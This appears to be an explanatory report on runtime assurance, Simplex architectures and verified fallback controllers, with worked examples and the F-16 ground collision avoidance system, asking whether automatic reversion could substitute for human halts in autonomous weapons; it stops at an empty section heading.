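# Runtime assurance and verified fallback controllers as alternatives to human halts in autonomous weapons

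## What are runtime assurance, a fallback controller and a human halt?

Runtime assurance is a way of operating a machine safely when nobody can show in advance that its main controller is safe. A simple component monitors the machine as it runs. When the machine is about to break a stated safety limit, a second controller, simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, takes over. Engineers have applied the method to cars, spacecraft, robot arms and aircraft, including the F-16 fighter, where it pulls the jet out of a dive if the pilot does not. Autonomous weapons raise the further question of whether an automatic takeover could do a job that a person would otherwise do.

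Suppose an armed drone flies under the control of a neural network, a program whose behavior comes from training on examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Near its target, it encounters thick smoke from a burning refinery and jamming that degrades its satellite positioning. The network's training never covered that combination. The drone can continue under the network's control. It can switch to a small program that engineers have checked, which makes it lock its weapon, climb to a preset altitude and circle. Or it can stop engaging and refer the decision on whether to attack to a person.

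In automatic reversion, an autonomous weapon switches to its fallback controller without asking anyone, whereas in a human halt it stops and waits for a person to decide what happens next. The two might look identical from the ground, since in both cases a drone is circling with its weapon locked.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Commercial aviation tolerates the gravest failures only if they are "extremely improbable", which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) puts at about one per billion flight hours. Not every aircraft has to meet that figure. For computers used in safety-critical control, Lala and Harper give maximum acceptable failure probabilities from about one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion per hour, depending on whether the use is military or civil.

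If failures arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). That chance falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ, so ruling out the civil rate of one in a billion with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand drones flying day and night would need more than three centuries. At the lenient end of the range, the trial would take 30,000 hours, which a test fleet could fly. But the result would hold only for the conditions in the trial, which would not include the smoke over the refinery, and only for the version of the network that flew, so retraining the network would mean starting the trial again.

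The alternative to testing is verification, which means showing by proof or exhaustive analysis that a system meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Unlike a test, which samples some of the situations a machine might face, a proof covers every situation its assumptions allow. Verification does not show that the requirements themselves are right. For example, a proof that a drone never descends below 150 meters does not show that 150 meters is a sensible minimum altitude. Engineers use the term validation for checking whether the requirements are right.

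Proofs of this kind work well on small programs but badly on large networks. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, observed that most methods for analyzing learned models could not handle the networks in real applications, which may have millions or billions of parameters. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still report severe problems with scale, as well as problems with specification, which faster computers will not solve. To prove that a network recognizes military trucks correctly, someone would first have to define mathematically what a military truck looks like to a camera.

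Runtime assurance avoids the problem by leaving the network unverified and verifying the small components around it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the main controller changes. They also caution that the method is meant to add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

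### The parts of a Simplex system

The Simplex architecture is the form of runtime assurance that switches control completely from one controller to another. Other forms adjust the main controller's commands instead of replacing them. Simplex has five parts, and the safety argument depends on a different property of each.

| Part | What it does | What the safety argument needs from it |
|---|---|---|
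| Primary controller | Carries out the mission; on the drone, the neural network | Nothing |
| Monitor | Works out the machine's state from sensor readings and predicts whether a safety limit is about to be broken | Estimates within a known margin of error, early enough to act on |
| Decision logic | Sends either the primary controller's command or the fallback controller's to the machine | Selects the primary controller only while the fallback could still rescue the machine afterwards |
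| Fallback controller | Keeps the machine within its limits by some simple maneuver | Success from every state in which it might receive control |
| Physical system, or "plant" | Moves, senses and responds: airframe, engine, sensors, control surfaces | Behavior that matches the engineers' model of it |

Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a remote-controlled car on a track between two walls. The monitor must locate the car to within 0.25 meters, and the fallback controller must keep it at least 0.5 meters from the wall. The decision logic lets the primary controller drive only while the car is at least 0.75 meters from the wall, which leaves the fallback controller room to act before the car reaches the 0.5-meter limit.

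The design is unusual because its guarantee is the same whether the primary controller is a neural network, a human pilot or a program full of bugs, hence the "Nothing" in the table's first row. Musau and colleagues compare the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which even a wayward student may drive as long as the instructor can step in. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) states that, in exchange for that freedom, engineers must verify both the fallback controller and the logic that switches to it.

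The decision logic could easily keep the system safe by always selecting the fallback controller, but, as Musau and colleagues note, the machine might then never do its job. The hard part is letting the primary controller run as much as possible without losing the ability to recover.

The physical system's row shows how the guarantee depends on the real world. Crenshaw writes that no such architecture can promise absolute safety, because it protects only the properties that the system can observe. If a sensor reports that the wall is a meter away when the car is touching it, the car still crashes, even though every component can be working as designed.

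### Where the design came from

Simplex began as an answer to a problem that Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Department of Defense sponsors, were studying in the early 1990s. Industrial and military systems were stuck with outdated computers because their operators were afraid to change the software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had demonstrated a way to improve yield and quality at pilot scale. The plant never adopted it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left and the last attempt to modify them had stopped the process.

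The usual protection against computer failure was to run the same program on several machines and use the majority's output. But copies of a program share its mistakes, and voting makes upgrades difficult, a problem Sha and colleagues called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote them and the upgrade has no effect, but if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version makes the system fail.

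Sha and colleagues proposed letting the versions differ, so long as each satisfied the same stated requirements. New code would run under a trusted "safety unit" that could take back control. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod standing upright on a moving cart. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it was running and add any bugs they liked. They reported that the changes could improve the balancing but could not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) later applied the design to a step in chip manufacturing.

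The wider argument came in 2001, when Sha published *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* in the magazine *IEEE Software*. Many engineers believed that writing several different versions of a program makes a system more robust, and Sha asked whether that was true. He started from three premises: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. A simple formula fits all three. The probability R that a program runs for a time t without failing is

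R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's logical complexity (roughly, how many steps it takes to check that it is correct), E is the effort its developers put in, and k is a constant.

By the formula, splitting a fixed budget among several versions of a component can make a system less reliable. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois, *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which draw on Sha's own, give the example of a component that fails on average once in ten years and so has about a 90% chance of getting through its first year. If three teams share the same budget to write three versions that vote, each version gets a third of the effort and fails three times as often. The chance that at least two of them last the year is then about 83%. If the developers instead split the budget equally between the full component and a backup one-tenth as complex, the formula gives a 99.6% chance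 that at least one of the two is still working after a year.

That last figure is somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that the two programs fail independently and that the switch between them never errs. According to Foo's seminar presentation of *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha conceded that such assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The backup also offers less than the component it replaces. The Illinois slides give the example of power steering, where a mechanical link still lets the driver steer when the power fails, but with more effort. Sha advised identifying the function that a system must not lose, building a simple and reliable component for it, and letting the complex software supply everything else. Foo says the Boeing 777 follows this pattern, with a sophisticated new flight controller backed by an older one based on the 747's.

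Foo lists neural networks among the hard-to-verify technologies that Sha had already assigned to the complex side of the system. A network that nobody can verify poses much the same problem as a program that an audience member has just filled with bugs, and in both cases the protection comes from outside the suspect code.

### Stopping and resuming

A human halt involves two decisions, one to stop the weapon from engaging and one to let it start again (re-authorization). A rule that a weapon must "halt and wait for a human" treats them as a single decision, although they call for different evidence and the same person or system need not make both.

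Runtime assurance was built for conditions that instruments can measure. Whether a drone is about to hit the ground or leave its assigned area depends on its position, speed and altitude, which a monitor can check many times a second. Returning control to the complex controller received much less attention, because it mattered little in the early applications. In the pendulum system Crenshaw describes, the complex controller has control whenever the rod is inside the tighter of two stability limits, and the simple controller has it otherwise. Once the rod is steady, the complex controller's untested code takes over again, and if it misbehaves, the simple controller steadies the rod again.

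Engineers have terms for the second decision. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which hand control back as soon as the machine has returned to a safe state, from latched systems, which keep the fallback controller in charge until a specified release condition holds. The designer chooses that condition, which could be a timer, a self-test or a person's consent.

This choice matters for the drone over the refinery. A few seconds after reverting, it is circling steadily at a safe height, so an unlatched system would return control to the network at once, even though the smoke is still there. The drone's altitude and airspeed don't show whether the network has mistaken a bus for a missile launcher, or whether civilians have entered the area since the mission began. Also, no fallback controller can recall a missile after launch, whereas the pendulum's simple controller could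 always catch the rod again.

A designer can assign the decision to stop a weapon separately from the decision to let it attack again. A monitor could stop the weapon and a person could release it, which an engineer would call latched reversion with a human release condition. A monitor could also do both, or an operator watching a video feed could order the stop when no monitor has detected a problem. Current US policy requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as intended to end it or get its operator's input before continuing, which already allows more than one of these arrangements. Whether automatic reversion can replace a human halt is therefore two questions: whether a monitor and a fallback controller can stop a weapon at least as dependably as a person can, and whether any automatic check could justify letting it attack again.

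## How does the system decide when to take control, and why is that safe?

The monitor must switch to the fallback controller before the machine breaks a limit, because by then the fallback may be unable to prevent the damage. It decides when to switch by running a calculation many times a second. For the simpler versions of that calculation, engineers can prove that the machine stays within its limits indefinitely, whatever the primary controller does. The proof takes only a few lines, but it depends on a distinction between two sets of states.

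### The constraint set and the safe set

Hobbs and colleagues describe a machine by its state x, a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading. They write each safety limit as a function φ(x) that must stay at or above zero. If two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 meters apart, φ is the distance between them minus 30. If a drone must stay at or above 150 meters, φ is its altitude minus 150. The constraint set contains every state in which all of these functions are at least zero, so a machine in the set is not currently breaking any limit.

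Someone has to write the function before a monitor can compute it. Writing one for an altitude limit is easy, but nobody has a function of this kind for determining whether the vehicle below is a school bus, and the proofs do not cover limits without one.

A machine can be in the constraint set, meaning it is not currently violating any safety constraint, and still be unable to avoid violating one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything. But it will reach the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and to stop in two feet it would have to brake at almost 170 times the acceleration of gravity. Good brakes on a dry road reach about 1 g, so the car would need more than 300 feet to stop.

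The safe set excludes such states and contains only those from which the fallback controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. The set is forward invariant under the fallback, meaning that a machine that starts in the set with the fallback in charge never leaves it. Because the definition depends on the fallback, engineers can't define a safe set until they choose a fallback controller, and a weaker fallback gives a smaller set.

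Engineers can sometimes design a system so that every state within the safety limit is also recoverable. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, studied a spacecraft approaching another under a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer, down to 0.2 meters per second at contact. They calculated that the thrusters were strong enough to hold the craft to that limit at every distance they considered, so any state that obeyed the limit was also recoverable. Most limits don't guarantee this. An aircraft can be above its altitude floor, for example, but descending too fast to avoid crossing it.

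### A car and a wall

The main worked example in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues is a car driving straight at a wall. The original has no units, but this report uses meters and seconds to make the example easier to picture. The position x₁ is zero at the wall and negative in front of it, so x₁ = −8 means the car is 8 meters from the wall. The speed toward the wall is x₂. The command u is an acceleration from −1 (full braking) to 1. The fallback controller always applies full braking.

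From a speed of x₂, full braking takes x₂ seconds and covers x₂²/2 meters. The car has −x₁ meters available, so it can stop in time if x₂²/2 is no more than −x₁. Doubling both sides and moving everything to one side gives

h = −2x₁ − x₂²

and the car is in the safe set when h is at least zero. (A car that is standing still or reversing is safe anywhere short of the wall.) The value of h is twice the distance that would remain between the car and the wall after an emergency stop. At 8 meters the highest safe speed is 4 meters per second, because 16 − 4² = 0. With brakes half as strong, it would be about 2.8.

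Suppose the car is 8 meters from the wall and moving at 3.9 meters per second. Then h is 16 − 15.21 = 0.79, so the car is safe, though not by much. The decision logic runs every tenth of a second, and the primary controller commands full acceleration. The table shows where that command and two alternatives would put the car a tenth of a second later.

| Command | Position | Speed | h | Result of full braking from there |
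|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate (u = 1) | −7.605 | 4.0 | −0.79 | Hits the wall, with 0.395 m too little room |
| Coast (u = 0) | −7.610 | 3.9 | 0.01 | Stops 0.005 m short |
| Brake (u = −1) | −7.615 | 3.8 | 0.79 | Stops 0.395 m short |

After accelerating, the car would still be more than seven meters from the wall, well inside the constraint set. The decision logic rejects the command to accelerate anyway, because no later command could prevent the crash. The logic would narrowly allow the car to coast, and braking leaves h unchanged.

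### Testing the next state against a set computed in advance

The table follows the simpler of two switching algorithms that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Before the machine runs, engineers work out a safe set and store a formula for it, as with h above. During operation, the decision logic predicts the next state from the current state and the primary controller's command. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the logic passes the command through. Otherwise, it substitutes the fallback controller's command.

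The safety proof is by induction, starting with the machine in the safe set. If the logic passes the primary controller's command, the next state is also in the safe set, because the logic has checked that it is. If the logic substitutes the fallback's command, the next state is still in the safe set, because the set is forward invariant under the fallback. The same reasoning applies to every later state. Since the safe set lies inside the constraint set, the machine never breaks a limit.

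Engineers have to prove that the set is invariant. For the car, this takes one line of calculus. While the car moves toward the wall, h changes at a rate of −2x₂(1 + u). Full braking sets u to −1, which makes the rate zero, so h cannot fall while the fallback controls the car. The proof does not depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands, so the guarantee holds for any primary controller.

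The induction holds only if the machine is inside the safe set when the system switches on. It also assumes that the prediction of the next state is right, which depends on the model and the sensors. Designers therefore usually leave a buffer, handing control to the fallback when h falls below a small positive margin instead of waiting for it to reach zero. The formula that Hobbs and colleagues print for this trigger has its inequality reversed, and as written would engage the fallback when the machine is safe. They recommend choosing a fallback that moves the machine out of the buffer and back into the interior of the safe set, so that it can return if a gust or a sensor error pushes it slightly over the boundary.

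### Simulating the fallback on board

A formula as simple as h isn't always available. An aircraft's state can include a dozen or more numbers linked by complicated equations, and engineers may be unable to describe its safe set at all. The second algorithm needs no such description because it only checks whether the fallback would succeed if it took over from a given state.

The decision logic again predicts the state that the primary controller's command would produce, then simulates the fallback controller from that state for a fixed number of steps. The command passes if the simulated machine breaks no limit on the way and ends in a backup set, which is Hobbs and colleagues' term for a small region that engineers have already shown to be safe indefinitely.

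For the car, the backup set can be every state in which it is short of the wall and either stationary or backing away. If the primary controller accelerates from 3.9 to 4 meters per second, the simulated car brakes for about three seconds but still hits the wall. If it brakes at once instead, it stops 0.395 meters short. These results match the formula's, though the logic does not use the formula.

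Without the backup set, a four-second simulation would show only that the machine is safe for four seconds. An aircraft diving toward a mountain ten seconds away would pass the check. If the simulation ends inside the backup set, the machine can stay safe indefinitely, because the fallback can keep it there. Cars and helicopters can use a standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so engineers use a circular holding pattern, and for spacecraft they can use an orbit that repeats without burning fuel. The circle that the drone over the refinery flies at its preset altitude would be a backup set, provided no hill or airspace boundary crosses it.

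The induction works here too, but we must also show that the states that pass the test form an invariant set. If a state passes, its simulated path of, say, 40 steps stays within the limits and ends in the backup set. After the fallback flies one step, the machine is at the second point of that path, with 39 steps left, all within the limits. One more step can be added at the end, and it stays in the backup set because the fallback never leaves that set. The new state therefore has its own 40-step path that meets both conditions, so it passes the test as well.

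*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the test to a single number. That number is the lower of two values, the smallest safety margin anywhere along the simulated path and the margin by which the path's end lies inside the backup set. It serves the same purpose as h does for the car, and the state is safe if it is at least zero. Because the system checks the fallback's path anew each time, it can even use fallback controllers that nobody has verified.

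### What to compute in advance

The better method depends on the machine. Computing the safe set beforehand leaves little computation to do on board, which helps small aircraft with tight limits on weight and power. But the methods for finding such sets scale badly with the number of state variables, and they often produce a set much smaller than the true one.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a weight on a damped spring, whose position and speed must each stay between −1 and 1, so the constraint set is a square when plotted. A standard technique finds an ellipse inside the square that the weight never leaves once it has entered, but the ellipse covers only about 69% of the square. If the weight is at 0.9 and moving back toward the center at 0.5, it is outside the ellipse, and a monitor that had stored only the ellipse would switch to the fallback. A monitor that ran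 a simulation would let the primary controller continue, because the weight would enter the ellipse within half a second without breaking a limit. Simulation therefore lets the monitor recognize safe states outside the ellipse, even though engineers can't easily describe the full set of safe states.

Simulation is also easier to adapt when the machine changes. If a drone drops a bomb and becomes lighter, the monitor needs only a new figure for its mass, whereas a stored safe set might have to be computed again from scratch. But the monitor's decisions are only as good as its forecasts, which become less accurate the further ahead it simulates. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a longer simulated path is more sensitive to noise. A shorter one is more reliable but restricts the machine. If the monitor for the car looked only two seconds ahead, it could never approve a speed above 2 meters per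 second, because a faster car would still be moving when the simulation ended. That limit is half the safe speed at 8 meters from the wall.

A monitor that checks a simulated path every tenth of a second could also miss a brief violation between checks. This can't happen with the car, because h never rises as the car approaches the wall, so h is lowest at the end of each step. For other machines, engineers can use smaller steps or tighten the limits enough to allow for what happens between checks.

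Some designs combine the two approaches. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025), Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues prove a small region safe before the machine starts, then enlarge it during operation. When the primary controller's next command would take the machine outside the region, their software computes where the fallback would take it from there. If every path leads back into the proven region, or into a new closed loop that breaks no limit, the software adds those states to the region and lets the command through. The enlarged region is still invariant because the fallback keeps the machine inside it from every new state.

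They tested this on a simulated racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The fallback steered the car to the center of the track and stopped it. On a desktop computer, the initial proof took about 20 minutes, each extension took less than a second, and a routine check took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap needed many extensions, but later laps settled at around 40 each because the car kept returning to places the software had already cleared.

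The software proved blocks of neighboring states safe, rather than single states, so that each proof covered more. Larger blocks meant fewer proofs, but more of them failed. Over seven and a half laps, quadrupling the blocks' width cut successful extensions from 2,945 to 803 and raised fallback interventions from 123 to 268. Even a second is a long time for a racing car, and Maderbacher and colleagues note that most machines will not have the computing power to finish a proof on the spot. Such a machine can revert to the fallback and add the result to its safe region later.

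### Allowing for what the engineers don't know

Real brakes fade, wind pushes aircraft sideways, and position readings are slightly off, so a command can lead to several possible next states rather than exactly one, as in the examples so far. Engineers can handle this with a reachable set, which contains every state the machine might be in at a given time if disturbances and errors stay within stated bounds. A command then passes the test only if every possible path under the fallback stays within the limits and ends in the backup set.

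Suppose the car's brakes deliver between 90% and 100% of their rated force. If the car starts braking 8 meters from the wall at 3.8 meters per second, it stops 0.78 meters short at full force, but at 90% it hits the wall because it needs two more centimeters to stop. Since either outcome is possible, the decision logic has to count the state as unsafe. The uncertainty lowers the highest safe speed at 8 meters from 4 to about 3.79 meters per second.

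Exact reachable sets are usually impossible to compute, so the software computes a larger set that is certain to contain the real one. As a result, the monitor may raise false alarms, but it will not miss a danger that the stated bounds allow. Many programs represent this larger set as a box, which gives a lowest and highest value for each variable in the state. Hobbs and colleagues describe a technique that works for a large class of systems and finds such a box from a single simulation of a related system with twice as many variables.

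Musau and colleagues showed that small computers can do this fast enough. The program on their one-tenth-scale racing car checked one second ahead and had 25 milliseconds for each check. It started with coarse boxes and, while time remained, repeated the calculation with steps half as long to make the boxes tighter. On the car's own computer, checks took about 10 milliseconds on average, and no more than about 0.03% exceeded the limit.

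Musau and colleagues' check projects the primary controller's command forward for one second, as if the controller held it constant, and looks for overlap between the resulting boxes and any wall, obstacle or other car. This predicts a collision but, unlike the algorithms above, does not establish that the fallback can still avoid it. They chose one second because the car could stop in about that time at the speeds they used, so the guarantee depends on a separate assumption that the fallback works.

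Uncertainty also makes the system more cautious. In simulations where the car knew its exact position and had an accurate model of itself, a neural network steered about 80% of the time and the fallback steered the rest. When Musau and colleagues allowed the model's parameters to be off by up to 20%, the network's share fell to 63%, and at 45% it fell to 38%. When the car had to estimate its position from its sensors, the network's share started at 77% and fell to less than 2%, because the boxes had grown so large that the monitor judged almost everything the network did to be dangerous. Jamming would make the position of the drone over the refinery less certain, so a monitor of this kind would switch to the fallback more often, in many cases with no boundary or hillside nearby.

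### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching between controllers can be rough even when it is provably safe. If the primary controller in the wall example keeps commanding full acceleration, the decision logic brakes the car from 3.9 to 1.9 meters per second, allows a tenth of a second of acceleration, and brakes again until the car stops half a centimeter from the wall. The car then alternates between full acceleration and full braking, moving back and forth within two centimeters of the wall.

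Engineers call this rapid alternation chatter, and it can wear out motors and control surfaces. One remedy is to delay the return of control. Musau and colleagues returned control to the primary controller only after it had issued acceptable commands for 30 consecutive cycles, or 1.5 seconds. A latched system can delay the return for longer.

Another remedy is to change the primary controller's command by as little as possible. The method starts from a result that the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. If h is never falling at the moment it reaches zero, then it never drops below zero, and the machine stays in the safe set. On its own, this rule would have no effect until the machine was exactly on the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that applies everywhere:

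rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any function that is zero at zero and increases with h. The inequality lets h fall quickly far from the boundary but only slowly near it, and h cannot fall at all at the boundary. If α(h) = h, for example, h can shrink no faster than e^(−t), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Engineers call the inequality a barrier constraint, and they call h a control barrier function if some available command always satisfies it.

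At each moment the software looks for the command u that satisfies the constraint with the smallest squared difference from the primary controller's command. This is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. For the car, the constraint is −2x₂(1 + u) + α(h) ≥ 0. Full braking makes the first term zero, so at least one permissible command always exists while the car is in the safe set.

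The table compares the two approaches when the car is 8 meters from the wall, the primary controller commands full acceleration (u = 1), and α(h) = h.

| Speed | h | Command after switching | Command after minimal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 12.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 7.00 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 3.5 | 3.75 | 1 | −0.46 |
| 3.9 | 0.79 | −1 | −0.90 |
| 4.0 | 0.00 | −1 | −1 |

Under switching, the command jumps from full acceleration to full braking at about 3.8 meters per second. Minimal correction starts earlier and tightens gradually. A steeper α delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. With α(h) = 10h, the car would be more or less coasting at 3.9 meters per second. "Minimal" means the smallest change that the chosen constraint allows. At 3 meters per second, minimal correction cuts this car's acceleration even though the car is well within the safe set, whereas the switching system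 would leave the primary controller in command.

Engineers who use minimal correction must still find a safe set. Using only the distance to the wall as h, for instance, would fail, because that distance changes at a rate set by the car's current speed, which no command can alter instantly. The version with a stored formula needs no fallback controller for its calculation, but Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping one in case the software finds no permissible command.

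Minimal correction is smoother than switching but more complex and takes more computing, according to Dunlap and colleagues. How much computing it takes depends on the machine. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) compares solving the quadratic program with a general-purpose solver and with ready-made formulas. The formulas were faster when the command had many components and there were few constraints, and the solver was faster in the opposite case.

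The computation required increases steeply when the safe set comes from simulation, because the software must then work out how a small change in the current state would alter the entire simulated path. Singletary and colleagues considered that impractical for a detailed aircraft model, so they blended the pilot's and fallback's commands instead, which does not require a quadratic program. The blend uses a weight λ between 0 and 1 that depends on how near the aircraft is to the edge of the safe set. At 0 the pilot's command passes unchanged, at 1 the fallback's command replaces it, and in between the aircraft receives a mixture of the two.

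They tested the system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. Over five flights from Edwards Air Force Base, they ran 14 scenarios with limits on g-forces, on maximum and minimum altitude, and on the area the jet could enter, alone and in combination. A human pilot flew the jet and in some cases deliberately tried to break the limits, but the system held the aircraft within them every time. Fourteen scenarios are far too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that the calculation can run on a fast jet and keep it within limits even when the pilot tries to break them.

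Blending works for commands that vary by degree, such as steering and throttle, but not for a command to release a missile, which the aircraft either carries out or doesn't. The system must pass or block that command, as a Simplex switch does, and must decide before the release.

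## What has the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system shown?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, put the on-board simulation method into routine use on a fighter jet. Its fallback controller is an autopilot that flies a single maneuver, and its primary controller is the human pilot. The pilot counts as unverified because nobody can prove that a person will never faint in a hard turn or become disoriented in a cloud. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, attributed 75% of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain, which means flying a working aircraft into the ground.

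Engineers had a working version of the system by the early 1990s, but it took two more decades to reach squadrons. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the program stopped because of data on accidents involving disoriented pilots. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had counted accidents without accounting for hours flown. After correcting for this, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical faults. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in the fall of 2014.

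### One maneuver, started as late as possible

Auto GCAS gets the jet's position and velocity from satellite and inertial navigation and carries a digital map of terrain heights. The software continuously predicts the path the jet would take if an automatic recovery began at that moment, and compares it with a profile of the ground ahead, raised by a safety buffer. While the predicted path clears the profile, the system doesn't intervene, even if the pilot is diving at a mountainside. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches the profile. The autopilot then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and returns control once the jet will clear the terrain.

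How early the recovery has to start depends mostly on speed. Suppose a jet with its wings already level is diving at an angle γ below the horizon. If it keeps a constant speed v and pulls n times the force of gravity, the height it loses before it is flying level is

(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration of gravity. In a 55-degree dive at 400 knots, a 5 g pull uses up about 1,400 feet. At 652 knots it uses up about 3,800 feet, because the loss grows with the square of the speed. Rolling the wings level first costs more height. At the higher speed, the jet falls about 900 feet during each second of the roll.

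The system uses a fixed escape maneuver, though software could in principle search for the best escape from each situation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can verify a fixed maneuver in advance, that it needs little computing power, and that pilots trust it because it matches their training. The drawback is a smaller safe set, so the system will intervene when the jet is running out of room to climb, even if the pilot could still escape by turning. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft consider three or more maneuvers, and one common approach is to wait to intervene until only one of them would still work.

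### An unconscious student over Arizona

The best-documented rescue happened on May 5, 2016. A student pilot from an allied country, call sign Ocho, was training with the Arizona Air National Guard and rolled into a hard turn at just over 17,000 feet (about 5,200 meters). At more than 8 g, the blood drained from his brain, he passed out without the tunnel vision that usually warned him, and the jet went into a dive.

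His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, was watching from another F-16. Hobbs and colleagues write that he radioed "two recover" as the student's jet fell through 12,500 feet, and again at 11,000 feet, just after a recorded voice in the cockpit had begun warning of low altitude. Auto GCAS took over at about 9,000 feet, as O'Sullivan shouted the order a third time. AviationSafetyX Wiki's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes the cockpit video, puts the takeover at 8,760 feet, with the jet at 652 knots and its nose almost 55 degrees below the horizon. The jet rolled upright and pulled up. By Shapiro's account, its lowest point was under 4,400 feet, less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

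These figures roughly fit the formula. A jet that started its recovery at 8,760 feet, with a one-second roll and a 5 g pull, would level off at about 4,000 feet. The match is inexact partly because the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder himself. Accounts differ more on how long the dive lasted. Hobbs and colleagues say the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the wiki gives 20 seconds for the dive before the recovery. The longer figure fits better with a dive that began as a turn and steepened gradually.

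Ocho told Thuloweit that he woke to the word "recover," saw the ground coming up fast and started to pull. The automatic recovery had begun by then.

O'Sullivan recognized the danger about 3,500 feet before Auto GCAS acted, though the system was designed to wait. The autopilot could move the controls, whereas O'Sullivan could only talk to the unconscious pilot. The rescue is therefore good evidence for giving a fallback the power to act when the person in charge cannot, but much weaker evidence that software recognizes danger better than an attentive supervisor does.

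### Why preventing collisions came last

The designers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues call this ranking critical to the system's acceptance, even though it puts the system's purpose last.

Shapiro explains what the first two require. To do no harm, the system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger. To avoid interfering, it must let pilots fly low, fight other aircraft, attack ground targets and keep close formation. These activities can bring a jet near the ground or other aircraft, where an unexpected 5 g climb could itself cause an accident.

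The ranking also makes sense because real emergencies are rare. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with 12 saves since late 2014, about one a year, and reports that more than 600 F-16s have it. If each jet flew 200 hours a year, there would be about one save per 120,000 flight hours. A system that also took over unnecessarily once every 1,000 hours would give pilots about 120 nuisance activations for each save.

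Pilots can turn the system off. One told psychologists studying the program that a single false fly-up, an automatic climb when no collision is imminent, would probably lead pilots to do so. A more cautious system might therefore prevent fewer crashes, because pilots would keep it off more of the time.

Later testing kept the same priorities. When the system moved to the F-35, a newer fighter, its test director, Tucker Hamilton, told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the first objective was to do no harm, and he warned pilots not to use the system as a crutch. NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy* describes a low-level flight through West Virginia in June 2019, flown to confirm that the software raised no false alarms close to the ground.

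### The 1.5-second criterion

To avoid nuisance activations, where a recovery starts too early, the designers decided that it should begin only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. They measured this with "time available", which is how much longer the system could delay the recovery before the jet would just scrape the ground and barely survive.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-forces, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run, they rated the recovery's timing and aggressiveness and their own anxiety. The designers used these results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds, and counted an automatic recovery as free of nuisance if it began with less time available than that.

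Errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted path must together fit within the 1.5-second limit, which is about 450 feet of height in a dive that loses 300 feet per second. If the map could be wrong by 500 feet, the engineers would have to choose between a system that intervenes too early and one that sometimes lets the aircraft hit a hill. This is why the requirements cover the accuracy of the terrain data, and why Shapiro links the system's progress to better digital mapping.

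Pilots can choose between two buffer settings. The normal mode has enough buffer for most flying. The minimum mode uses a smaller buffer so that pilots can fly very low without unwanted climbs, but it protects them less.

The pilot can also start a recovery by hand, interrupt one in progress, or turn the system off. NASA describes the system as locking the pilot's controls during the recovery, which seems to conflict with the override that Lockheed Martin describes and with the rescued pilots who pulled up themselves during the recovery. Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn the system off made pilots trust it more. In effect, the pilot has the final say over a system meant for moments when the pilot cannot cope, which works because a pilot who has passed out is unlikely to override it.

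### When the system stays inactive

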